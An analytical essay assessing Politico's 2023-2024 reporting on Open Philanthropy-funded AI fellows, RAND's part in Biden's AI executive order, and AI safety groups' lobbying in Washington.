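# Politico's reporting on effective altruist funding and AI safety influence in Washington, 2023 to 2026

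## The money behind the fellows, and the first report of October 2023

In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon, who covers tech industry lobbying for Politico, began a series of reports on how money tied to effective altruism paid for congressional fellows, think-tank research and, later, lobbying on artificial intelligence (AI). Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, traced it to Oxford and Silicon Valley in the 2010s, when its followers worked mainly on poverty, infectious disease and animal welfare. Part of the movement now prioritizes existential risk from advanced AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Many people in Washington knew EA mainly through one of its biggest donors, Sam Bankman-Fried,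 the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

Most of the money in Bordelon's reports came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. By Matsakis's figures, it had spent more than $330 million on preventing harms from future AI models. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025.

The Horizon Institute for Public Service grew out of a hiring problem. Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, helped launch Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. He explained in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that he found people who knew the technology had no policy experience and few ways to get it. Open Philanthropy, already CSET's main funder, agreed to incubate a fellowship for such people, and Horizon became a separate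 nonprofit in 2022. Horizon fellows train for about ten weeks, then work for a year or two in a congressional office, federal agency or think tank. Most received $105,000 a year.

Congress had reason to want the fellows, because ChatGPT had made AI an urgent subject and few offices employed anyone who understood it. House offices lost 3,040 staff between 1979 and 2015, according to a Brookings Institution count cited in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows* by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The people pressing for AI rules disagreed about which dangers came first. Some put existential risk at the top, while others wanted Congress to deal with near-term harms, meaning bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and copyright infringement by systems already in use.

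Politico had covered a similar arrangement before, with a different donor. In March 2022 its reporter Alex Thompson described how Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, indirectly paid salaries in the White House science office. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) summarized the story for a privacy group. Thompson wrote about Schmidt again that December, and Senator Chuck Grassley followed up with a letter to the science office, noting that Schmidt's money reportedly reached the government through a nonprofit because his company could not pay the salaries directly. In September 2023 Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* described effective altruists as central to British AI policy. Bordelon's October story covered both donor-funded government staff and effective altruists' influence on policy.

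### The fellows on Capitol Hill

Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) opened with the claim that Open Philanthropy, acting through Horizon, paid the salaries of "more than a dozen AI fellows" in Congress, agencies and think tanks. Each of the three colleagues Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer relied on for AI legislation had a Horizon fellow, as did Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for AI companies. Bordelon asked their offices what the fellows did.

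| Office | Fellow | The office's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sen. Martin Heinrich (D-N.M.) | AI | Works under senior aides; the senator decides policy |
| Sen. Mike Rounds (R-S.D.) | AI | No response |
| Sen. Todd Young (R-Ind.) | Biosecurity | "Limited involvement in AI policymaking" |
| Sen. Richard Blumenthal (D-Conn.) | AI, straight from a job at OpenAI | Would not say whether the fellow worked on licensing |
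| House Science Committee | AI | Works under the direction of policy staff |
| Senate Commerce Committee | AI, since hired full-time | Worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act |

The reporting on the fellows' placements is well supported. Bordelon took many of the placements from Horizon's website, and no office denied any of them. He put the cost of the first cohort at nearly $3 million, and Open Philanthropy lists $2,869,940 for 15 named fellows. Ten of those 15 went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and two to Congress, so congressional fellows, the story's main focus, were a small part of the programme at its start.

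Bordelon also wrote that fellows "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills", but his evidence for this was weaker. He cited photographs of Heinrich's and Rounds's fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI in September, and a web page on which Open Philanthropy listed "drafting legislation" among a fellow's duties. That page, *Technology Policy Fellowship*, is a call for applicants. It shows what the foundation expected congressional fellows to do, and the duties would be familiar to most congressional aides. Bordelon did not identify a bill or clause that a fellow had written.

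### Conflict of interest, and what the law permits

Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on congressional oversight, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests. He said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress," which he called a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought the use of Horizon suggested an attempt to mask where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure.

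Zwetsloot replied that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said it was "misguided" to think that the foundation, its funders or its grantees were after money. Both men pointed out that other groups, including TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), also paid for congressional fellows.

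Bordelon wrote that the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits like Horizon pay fellows on Capitol Hill or in the federal government. The statute supports his claim about agencies. It allows a "Federal agency" to take on staff from an outside nonprofit if one of the nonprofit's principal functions is to offer advisory, research, educational or similar services to governments or universities concerned with public management. According to *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management, the agency may pay all, some or none of the cost.

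The U.S. Code's definition of "Federal agency" lists executive agencies, the courts and a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress and the Congressional Budget Office, but not senators' offices, House members' offices or committees. The personnel office can add "similar agencies" of the legislative branch, but a senator's personal office would not easily fit that description. Each chamber's own rules clearly do apply to fellows who work there.

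OPM's guidance for agencies also contains two conditions that Bordelon did not discuss. An assignee must first have held a career position with the sending organization for at least 90 days, and agencies should not use the programme "to facilitate career changes". Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that Horizon's mission was to get people a foot in the door and then, as far as possible, into permanent public service. It is fair to ask how Horizon reconciled that mission with OPM's guidance for its agency fellows, and this question is more precise than most of those in the article.

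A Senate fellowship must be mainly for the fellow's education, and the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Guide for Administrators* (2021) leaves that judgement to the supervising senator. Senate offices must file quarterly reports on anyone paid by an outside source. According to POGO, Senate fellows may not work on issues related to the interests of the company or industry that funds them, and must avoid even the appearance of a conflict. House fellows face similar restrictions but do not have to be reported. Neither chamber requires a fellowship programme to name its own donors, so a Senate fellow could comply by listing "Horizon" as the funder.

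Levine's answer therefore missed Stretton's point, because he addressed motive and the Senate rule concerns interests and appearances. But Stretton's case also had a gap. Horizon is neither a company nor an industry body, so finding a breach requires tracing Horizon's funding to Open Philanthropy and then to Moskovitz's investments. Stretton's broader proposal, that fellows do no work on a funder's policy interests, would cause trouble for many other sponsors. POGO itself had two fellows on House committees when it published its investigation, under a signed agreement not to work on anything that would benefit POGO. Enforcement was weak for everyone. POGO found that only 30 percent of the AAAS Senate fellows whom it could trace between 2008 and 2018 had filed both required forms.

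### How the programme chose its fellows

Zwetsloot and Levine both denied that anyone screened applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. Bordelon compared their denials with a Google document that Open Philanthropy had last updated in August 2022. The document listed people who shared the foundation's interest in "global catastrophic risks" and in the long-term effects of technology among the candidates the programme would consider. It also said that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect applicants "to share any particular worldview or affiliation". By October 2023 the language no longer appeared on Horizon's site.

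The passage suggests that the programme prefers people with certain interests, but it denies that they must hold particular beliefs. Someone can care about catastrophic risk and still think the danger from AI is small. In practice, a programme that recruits people with that interest will mostly attract those who take the danger seriously.

Older documents, which Bordelon did not cite, are stronger evidence against the denial. Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for the first cohort listed selection criteria, the first of which, after seniority, was "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". (Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority.) The organizers used their Technology Policy Fellowship account on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, to post the essay prompts, including one on how applicants' plans aligned with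 the foundation's goals. When a reader asked how the programme would differ from TechCongress and AAAS, the organizers answered in Open Philanthropy's *AMA* that fellows would have much the same experience, but selection would favour people who shared the foundation's focus on the long-term implications of AI and biosecurity. Two years later, Levine and Zwetsloot cited TechCongress and AAAS as Horizon's peers.

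All this concerns the cohort that started in 2022, before Horizon ran its own selection. Zwetsloot's denial was in the present tense and may well have been true when he made it. But Levine said that even while Zwetsloot's team worked as consultants, the foundation took no "active role" in screening fellows, training them or finding them placements. Consultants may have read the applications, but the foundation published the criteria in its own name, and its program officer for the fellowship was Luke Muehlhauser, who by October 2023 also sat on Anthropic's board.

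The fellows' work was more varied than the criteria suggest. One of the first 15 went to the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that some fellows had audited AI tools for equity or studied technology infrastructure in Africa.

He did not tell Bordelon what share of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. The Chronicle later named two other supporters, one of them the Maurice Amado Foundation. According to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the Amado foundation gave $25,000 over 2023 and 2024. Good Ventures, through which Moskovitz and Tuna do much of their giving, gave $11.8 million in 2023 alone. Several other large sums came through donor-advised funds, which do not reveal the original donor. Horizon may have made its decisions independently, but in 2023 it still depended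 heavily on its first funders.

### RAND, CSET and the licensing memo

The fellowship cost far less than the foundation's grants to think tanks. CSET received $55 million before its 2019 launch and another $42 million in 2021, and Bordelon reported that almost all its funding came from Open Philanthropy. RAND, a research organization that has advised the government since the Cold War, received $5.5 million in April 2023 for work on "potential risks from advanced AI" and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend both grants at his discretion. Matheny had been CSET's founding director and then a White House official, and in September 2023 he became one of five members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

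Jeffrey Hiday, a spokesperson for the think tank RAND, said that strict guidelines kept funders from influencing its analysis, and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee". Tessa Baker, a spokesperson for the think tank CSET, said that CSET had complete discretion over its research and that some of its researchers stressed the harms of current AI systems.

Bordelon's best original reporting concerned Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist and well-known effective altruist. On April 19, 2023, Alstott emailed several members of the Omidyar Network, the policy groups that eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up. He attached a detailed licensing plan, under which companies would need government permission to develop the most advanced AI. He wrote that he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties", that it was "not a RAND report", and that recipients should keep it and his name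 off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email and said Alstott wanted the document private because it was unfinished.

The email was stronger evidence for the story than job descriptions were, because it showed a person at an institution funded by Open Philanthropy privately pressing Congress for a specific policy. Bordelon noted that the email and the $5.5 million grant came in the same month. The timing does not show whether the grant influenced the email, and Hiday said that the money had no bearing on RAND's recommendations. In September Alstott testified on AI risks before a Senate subcommittee alongside Dewey Murdick, executive director of CSET, which Open Philanthropy also funded. Senator Mitt Romney said that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That December Bordelon wrote about RAND again, this time about its part in President Biden's order on AI,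 Executive Order 14110.

### Would licensing protect the leading firms?

Two inferences run through the article, and the argument over licensing carries one of them: that rules against catastrophic risk would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, the firms closest to the foundation. Bordelon set out the ties in detail:

- Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company Asana in 2016, and the two companies shared a board member, Adam D'Angelo.
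- Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017.
- Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021.
- Muehlhauser held one of Anthropic's four board seats.
- Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been the roommate of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

The list mixes different kinds of ties. Altman's stake in Asana gave him a reason to want Moskovitz to do well, but it is little evidence that Moskovitz had a reason to favor Altman. The OpenAI money was a grant for safety work with no equity attached, Levine said, and Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz's own investment in Anthropic matters most. He told Politico that he had invested to promote safety and that any returns "will be entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work." That rules out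 personal enrichment, though his philanthropy would still have more to spend if Anthropic did well. Karnofsky's marriage is an ordinary conflict of interest, and Bordelon printed no specific reply about it.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, said that only some companies could afford to comply with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". Levine argued that rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, would instead put costs on companies that "already have vast resources" and spare start-ups and independent researchers, whose systems are less dangerous. Bordelon wrote that many experts disputed this. He quoted Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who said that limits on who could do "risky" work would favour today's leaders but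 did not answer Levine's point about exemptions.

The answer depends on where the law sets the threshold. If licensing applies only above some level of capability or computing power, Levine is right that a small developer below it pays nothing. But a rival that wants to catch up has to cross the threshold and bear a cost that the leaders can more easily afford, as Raji argues. Neither argument is evidence that anyone backed licensing to benefit the leading firms. Altman favoured it, but Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". His opposition fits the theory poorly, because the foundation had closer ties to Anthropic than to Altman's company, OpenAI.

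### Did the network "take over"?

The other inference was that the network would draw Congress away from near-term harms. Raji called the network's fixation on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing" and expected it to produce "fundamentally inappropriate" policies. Venkatasubramanian, who spoke of "speculative science fiction", argued that Congress gives technology very little attention and may get only one attempt at AI: "And if you only have one shot, what do you do?" Hiday thought that analysts could and should discuss catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. Levine said that the foundation funded many grantees who did not share its concerns about catastrophe.

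Venkatasubramanian's mechanism is plausible, but the article gives no example of it, such as a privacy or bias bill that stalled because a committee had turned its attention to extinction risk. Bordelon describes it in the text only as a worry, and the line under the headline says only that the network was "potentially boxing out other worries".

The headline goes well beyond that. "Took over" would require that the network decided something, or at least that its opponents had lost their access. By October 2023 Congress had passed no licensing law. Raji had attended the Senate forum in September, Venkatasubramanian had co-written the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights the year before, and civil-rights groups had just held their own briefing on Capitol Hill, with Senator Cory Booker present. Raji said her side was outgunned by people who were "so organized" and "so homogenous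 in their ideology", and she had a strong case on money, because one foundation was paying for a good part of the outside expertise on advanced AI that Congress was using. That concentration of influence was serious and deserved a story, but it fell some way short of control.

Supporters and critics told Bordelon that the network had grown because Washington had so few technical staff of its own. Zwetsloot said he hoped for a day when programmes like his "are no longer necessary".

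### Reception

Within days, other outlets were retelling the story in stronger terms. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, Lazzaro (2023) wrote for Fortune that Politico had revealed an organization "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Bordelon had not used the word "covertly". Skaggs and Venkatasubramanian had complained of concealment, and Alstott's email gives their complaint some support. But Horizon published its fellows' biographies, and Open Philanthropy had posted the first cohort's names and host offices, along with the sum it paid. Miguel (2023) went further in *Big-money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington*, published in the right-wing magazine The New American. He described the foundation as "deep-pocketed companies" and presented profit as their purpose, which the critics in Bordelon's article had only suggested. Republican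 politicians later took up the Horizon story too.

Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about the article. One accused Politico of a history of bad-faith coverage and thought Bordelon had held the movement's critics to a much lower standard than its defenders. Another was frustrated that he had followed Levine's argument about start-ups with a rebuttal that contained no argument. A third called the point about overlapping investments, board seats and marriage "a very reasonable thing to say", and added that people who trusted Open Philanthropy less were not necessarily acting in bad faith. This reader guessed, with about 70 percent confidence, that Horizon would not look unusually risky compared with the ordinary dealings of companies and foundations on Capitol Hill, and asked for someone to check.

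## The December 2023 reports on RAND and on effective altruists in Washington

Bordelon's next story in the series, *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (December 2023), was about the AI industry's own money. It described six "rapid response" AI fellows whom the AAAS had placed in the Senate that October. Two worked for Heinrich and Rounds, who already had fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. The others went to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly and to the Banking Committee. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supplied about 35 percent of the money, and the rest came from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. These donors included Horizon, which Zwetsloot said had given $150,000 of "leftover general funds".

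The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was a strategic adviser to OpenAI. Over dinner in July, he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class of fellows would not start until September 2024, too late to help Congress with AI laws. He then wrote to friends who ran the companies. Mundie said he acted entirely on his own initiative. AAAS's chief program officer, Julia MacKenzie, said the companies had no say in who the fellows were or where they worked.

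Stretton, the POGO director who had criticized Horizon in October, called this a conflict of interest too, and asked how people would feel if large banks paid for staff on the Banking Committee. His objection applies better to the AAAS fellows than to Horizon's, because the Senate's rule is about funding from a company or industry, and five AI companies were paying part of the salaries, through AAAS, of fellows who worked on AI policy.

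Other people in the story blamed Congress. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute said that fellows leave within a year or two and take their expertise with them. Travis Moore, who founded TechCongress, said that two-thirds of his fellows wanted to stay on but just under a third could. TechCongress had started with money from LinkedIn's co-founder and later gave up corporate funding.

Politico's coverage of the fellowships does not support the charge that it singled out effective altruists. Bordelon asked the companies the same questions, quoted the same critic and wrote that the AAAS programme was "covered with AI industry fingerprints". The charge is more justified for the story he published at the end of the month.

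### RAND's part in the executive order

In mid-December, Bordelon published another article about RAND, *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order*. He reported that RAND staff had helped write Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30. His sources included an AI researcher and a recording of an internal RAND meeting. Senator Ted Cruz later summarized the story in a hostile letter to RAND, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. According to his summary, Alstott and others had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had worked particularly on section 4, which deals with safety and security.

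RAND employees voiced concern on the recording about the organization's work on AI. In the Politico newsletter *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, Schreckinger (2023) wrote that some of them feared RAND had become a vehicle for the movement's ideas since taking Open Philanthropy's money. According to Open Philanthropy, one gift supported RAND's graduate school and a center for China studies as well as AI work.

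RAND did not deny helping with the executive order. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) quoted a statement from its spokesman, Hiday, who described RAND's job as doing research and then sharing it with policymakers. According to Cruz's letter, a spokesperson also said that RAND had made initial recommendations for some provisions. In Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (2025), another spokesperson said that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that RAND's researchers had supplied "technical expertise and analysis" when policymakers asked for it.

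The AI researcher told Politico that RAND had been "the initial recommender for key provisions", a quote that the conservative site Liberty Nation repeated, and had therefore gone from a "technical assistance operation" to an "influence operation". This complaint is stronger if RAND offered proposals that nobody had requested, although much of Washington works that way. If the White House asked for them, RAND was doing what it has done for governments since the Cold War. RAND's two statements are compatible, since officials can ask for recommendations, but they don't establish who first thought of reporting rules for AI developers.

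### What the order required

The codified text, the White House's *EO 14110* (2024), told the Secretary of Commerce to act within 90 days under the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. Companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models would have to tell the government three things on a continuing basis:

- what training they were doing or planning, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
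- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and how they guarded them;
- how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to make it do harm, and what the company had done about the results.

Until Commerce set its own definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters had to report their location and total power if the machines could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10²⁶ operations.

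Section 4 did not require the kind of licence Alstott had proposed in his April email to the Omidyar groups. A company that filed its reports could continue training models and release any it chose.

### Six recommendations and section 4

Six weeks before Biden signed the order, Alstott made six recommendations to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). Cruz later wrote that the order "captures all six". A comparison with section 4 only partly supports that claim.

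| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 ordered |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who runs very large computations on them | Owners report clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second; Commerce proposes rules making cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations maintain security against theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold report the protections they have |
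| Independent assessors review these models before and during training and before release, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report their own test results; nobody can hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies and government share safety problems | Nothing |
| Sellers of gene synthesis services and machines check their customers | A federal framework encourages sellers to screen customers, and agencies make its use a condition of life-sciences funding |
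| Sellers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs | The same framework covers dangerous sequences but sets no length |

The shared figure of 10²⁶ is the most striking match. Alstott had offered it as a level several times above any existing system, and two groups working separately probably would not have chosen the same number and unit. But the match does not show whether the officials took the number from Alstott. He had worked in the White House science office and on the National Security Council before he joined RAND. If RAND was already sending drafts in September, he may have repeated in his testimony figures that he and the officials had discussed. Alstott and the officials could also have taken the number from other people working on computing thresholds.

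A match also cannot show what the order would have contained without RAND. Showing that would require successive drafts, or an account from the officials who chose between them. RAND's own statement about initial recommendations is better evidence than the match, because it puts RAND at the start of the process for at least some provisions. But section 4 lacks the safe harbour and the power to hold back unsafe models, both of which one would expect to find if RAND had been able to dictate the section.

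People outside RAND also had access to the White House. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order* centers on Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff whom Biden had put in charge of AI strategy, and describes him hosting Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and two colleagues in spring 2023. At most, the evidence supports the claim that RAND had substantial influence on one section of a long order. That makes Bordelon's phrase "key role" defensible, but not DailyAI's claim that RAND's consulting extended to "drafting the final documents". Whatever RAND gained was short-lived, because President Trump repealed the order within hours of returning to office in January 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported.

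### The letter to NIST

The order also gave work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that sets measurement standards and was to house a new AI Safety Institute. On December 14, six House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research for the institute. Bordelon covered the letter on December 26 in *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*.

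The lawmakers first objected to NIST's procedure. A spokeswoman for the committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, said that NIST officials told staff on November 2 that they planned to give grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. The officials then did not mention the plan at a public session on November 17 or at a staff briefing on December 11. The lawmakers also criticized the quality of AI safety research, writing that outside groups often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

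The lawmakers did not name either group. Bordelon identified RAND as one of them on the word of two anonymous people, an AI researcher and a policy professional at a major tech company. The policy professional's employer may have had a stake in how the government would test AI, which is a reason for some caution. The letter's footnotes partly supported their account. In them, the lawmakers listed a RAND report on AI and biosecurity as a worrying example of work without academic peer review. Lucas's spokeswoman would neither confirm nor deny that RAND was involved, and RAND did not respond. A NIST spokesperson said the agency was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no determinations.

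The headline therefore stated as fact a claim based on two unnamed sources and a footnote. Four days later Bordelon wrote, without attribution, that RAND was "in the running" for a federal grant despite concerns in Congress about its ties. The lawmakers put their names to concerns about competition, secrecy and evidence, but only the anonymous sources said that RAND's link to Open Philanthropy troubled the committee.

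Even so, the letter counts against the view that effective altruists had captured Congress. Horizon had placed a fellow with this committee, yet the committee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, were telling a federal agency to hold AI safety researchers to ordinary scientific standards.

### The portrait of December 30

At the end of 2023, Bordelon published a long feature, *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington*, which other sites published as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. He described effective altruists as "a small army of adherents" who were dominating Washington's approach to AI with the fervor of religious converts. He also called them "prophets of the AI apocalypse" and their belief "almost messianic".

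The two harshest terms came from people Bordelon interviewed. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a "cult" on the record. A biosecurity researcher in Washington, who asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders linked to the movement, said, "It's an epic infiltration." At least two other researchers also spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation or losing funding. Their fear is plausible, since Open Philanthropy funded much of their field, and it would explain why critics were hard to quote by name. But he gave no example of a researcher who had lost a grant for disagreeing.

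Some of Bordelon's evidence was gossip. Connell said that one could recognize members by their habit of going by three initials, like Sam Bankman-Fried. Washington politicians such as FDR, JFK and LBJ were also known by three initials. Tech-policy professionals mentioned a house in Northwest Washington where young effective altruists lived, and a tendency toward polyamorous relationships. A shared house could matter if its residents worked for a foundation's grantees and for the offices those grantees lobbied, but Bordelon did not pursue that. The polyamory had no bearing on policy. He also did not quote any of the young staffers whose domestic arrangements he described.

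Connell made a more serious allegation about her time at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. She said that her superiors repeatedly pressed researchers to concentrate on "global catastrophic biological risks", explicitly to secure future grants from Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson for the center replied that its work on large-scale biological threats "long predated" the foundation's first grant in 2016, and that the foundation had never paid it to work on existential risks. The center had recently held only one meeting on AI and biotechnology, the spokesperson said, without the foundation's money. The denial about existential risks did not answer Connell's claim, which concerned catastrophic risks, a much wider category. The reply, as Bordelon printed it, also did not address the alleged pressure on researchers.

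Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, objected to the idea that a focus on catastrophe was "a dismissal of all other research". He wrote that critics had called the foundation's pandemic work speculative before COVID, and that data on catastrophes that have not yet happened will always be limited. He acknowledged "genuine and important expert disagreement" about AI. His point about data is sound, but it doesn't help a funder choose which unprecedented disasters to prioritize.

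Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of the movement, insisted that effective altruists were sincere. He said of those who accused them of distracting Congress from present harms, "I think those people are full of it." He thought Washington could work on both kinds of risk at once. But he also called questions about racial bias in face recognition a "major distraction", the treatment of near-term harms that critics had complained about. Zach Graves, the executive director of Hammond's organization, was one of the feature's more skeptical voices.

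### How lawmakers responded

Bordelon's reporting from Capitol Hill does not fit the word "dominating" well. At a November screening of a film about AI and nuclear war, a director of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on existential risk, urged Representative Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to use. Lieu, whose tone changed the following year, was noncommittal and told Bordelon he was unsure that AI posed threats on the scale the institute described.

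Representative Valerie Foushee had complained at a hearing in October about "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Senator Cory Booker said that AI's immediate effects on hiring and advertising worried him more than a "Terminator nightmare", and Vice President Kamala Harris had criticized the focus on existential risk in a speech in Britain. All three are Black. Safiya Noble of the University of California, Los Angeles, said it was no surprise that Black members of Congress took the lead on near-term harms, because Black communities bear most of them.

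Others were more receptive. Senators Mitt Romney and Maggie Hassan said they thought more about AI's dangers than its benefits. Senator Rounds said he worried about AI-designed biological weapons, but he would not significantly slow American companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. Schumer said the experts at his forum disagreed, and that Congress would look at the risk seriously.

One of the anonymous researchers said that frightening exaggeration might impress a policymaker for a meeting or two, but that the policymaker forgets about it if the visitors never propose anything to do. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University and a former effective altruist, had heard rumors that people in Washington found the movement arrogant and out of touch. He also said the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" in the movement's favor.

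### Bordelon's own account

Bordelon had discussed RAND in the newsletter interview with Schreckinger, twelve days before the feature appeared. He said he did not think its closeness to the White House was unusual, but its leaders' connection to an ideological movement with ties to the top AI companies had raised eyebrows. Asked whether the movement's efforts were altruism or industry lobbying in disguise, he answered, "I don't think it's an either/or." He said even the critics believed that most of those involved were sincere.

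He thought there was "just not enough evidence" for some of the fears about frontier models, and that the funding discouraged people from saying so. By his account, Open Philanthropy often attached few conditions to a grant beyond the subject to be studied. But its money was hard to refuse, and researchers who thought the focus on existential risk excessive would not criticize it on the record. Think tanks then repeated one another until the priority seemed obvious. This is a better theory than the one Bordelon also mentioned, that tech companies were planting a distraction, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

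The complaint about evidence was strongest on bioweapons. Alstott had told the Senate that existing models could already assist "nonstate actors with biological attacks that would cause pandemics", but he cited no experiment. Raji said that a study by researchers with Open Philanthropy funding showed only that chatbots gave out information anyone could find on Google. Two anonymous biosecurity researchers went further and saw little to no evidence that even future models would significantly raise the risk. Tests on 2023 chatbots could cast doubt on Alstott's claim about existing models, but they could not settle what far more capable later models would do.

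### Hit pieces or lobbying coverage?

Effective altruists argued about the series on the EA Forum. In January 2024, a member who had been in the movement since 2011 posted a list of Politico's articles so that others would know how policymakers saw the movement. A newcomer to AI policy replied that an earlier Politico article seemed written in bad faith, and that an unexplained list of journalists' work would make the movement look like the conspiracy its critics imagined. The member who posted the list had read Bordelon's reports on other technology lobbies, found them about as critical, and doubted that he was especially hostile to effective altruism.

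The December stories mostly support his claim. Bordelon traced money, named offices and asked for comment, and he treated Microsoft's fellows as severely as Moskovitz's. The December 30 feature is the exception because it covered its subjects' love lives, which he probably wouldn't do in a story about IBM's lobbyists.

Members also disagreed about whether to answer. One thought the movement had already made the mistake of staying silent, leaving Émile Torres's claims in major publications unanswered until potential allies came to believe them. Torres is a former effective altruist who became a prominent critic, and Bordelon quoted Torres at length in the feature. Another member replied that rebuttals would not have mended relations with researchers on near-term harms, who had other grievances. Few people concerned with existential risk had spoken up for Timnit Gebru when she lost her job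 at Google after criticizing the harms of its AI. This member wanted the two camps to back each other's bills, since neither had a majority alone. A third objected that money spent on near-term harms would have to do more good than the same money spent on malaria nets or catastrophic risks.

Lieu's interview somewhat supports the case for an alliance. He asked Bordelon why so few of the people who came to him about AI asked him to regulate facial recognition.

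## The 2024 reports: safety groups start lobbying and industry overtakes them

For most of 2023, groups worried about existential risk tried to influence Congress through fellows and think tanks. In February 2024, Bordelon reported in *AI doomsayers funded by billionaires ramp up lobbying* that two nonprofits, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), had begun to lobby lawmakers directly. Both had registered their first lobbyists late in 2023, and each had spent close to $100,000 in the last three months of the year. Their funders included Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, which was backed by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn.

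CAIP wanted Congress to make AI developers liable for "severe harms", require permits for "high-risk" systems and let regulators pause projects in an emergency. The permits were a form of licensing, which Alstott had privately urged on congressional staff the year before. CAIP was now asking for it openly and was legally required to report what it spent. In its registration, which appears in ProPublica's *Lobbying by Center for AI Policy, Inc*, CAIP said it sought legislation against catastrophic risks from general-purpose AI. The only bill listed there, the AI Labeling Act, addressed the near-term harm of people mistaking AI-generated content for the real thing.

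Critics called the lobbying a smokescreen because they thought talk of apocalypse would raise barriers for smaller AI firms and distract from job losses and discrimination. The Technoskeptic's *Once You See the Big Tech Bias*, an angry reply to the article, ridiculed the idea that rich people were lobbying for regulation because they secretly did not want any. The critics' theory is more coherent than that, since a company could want rules that burden its rivals and crowd out rules on discrimination. But only the permits on CAIP's list fit the theory well. Liability and emergency pauses would fall first on whoever builds the most powerful models, so the list was an odd one for anybody trying to protect OpenAI or Anthropic.

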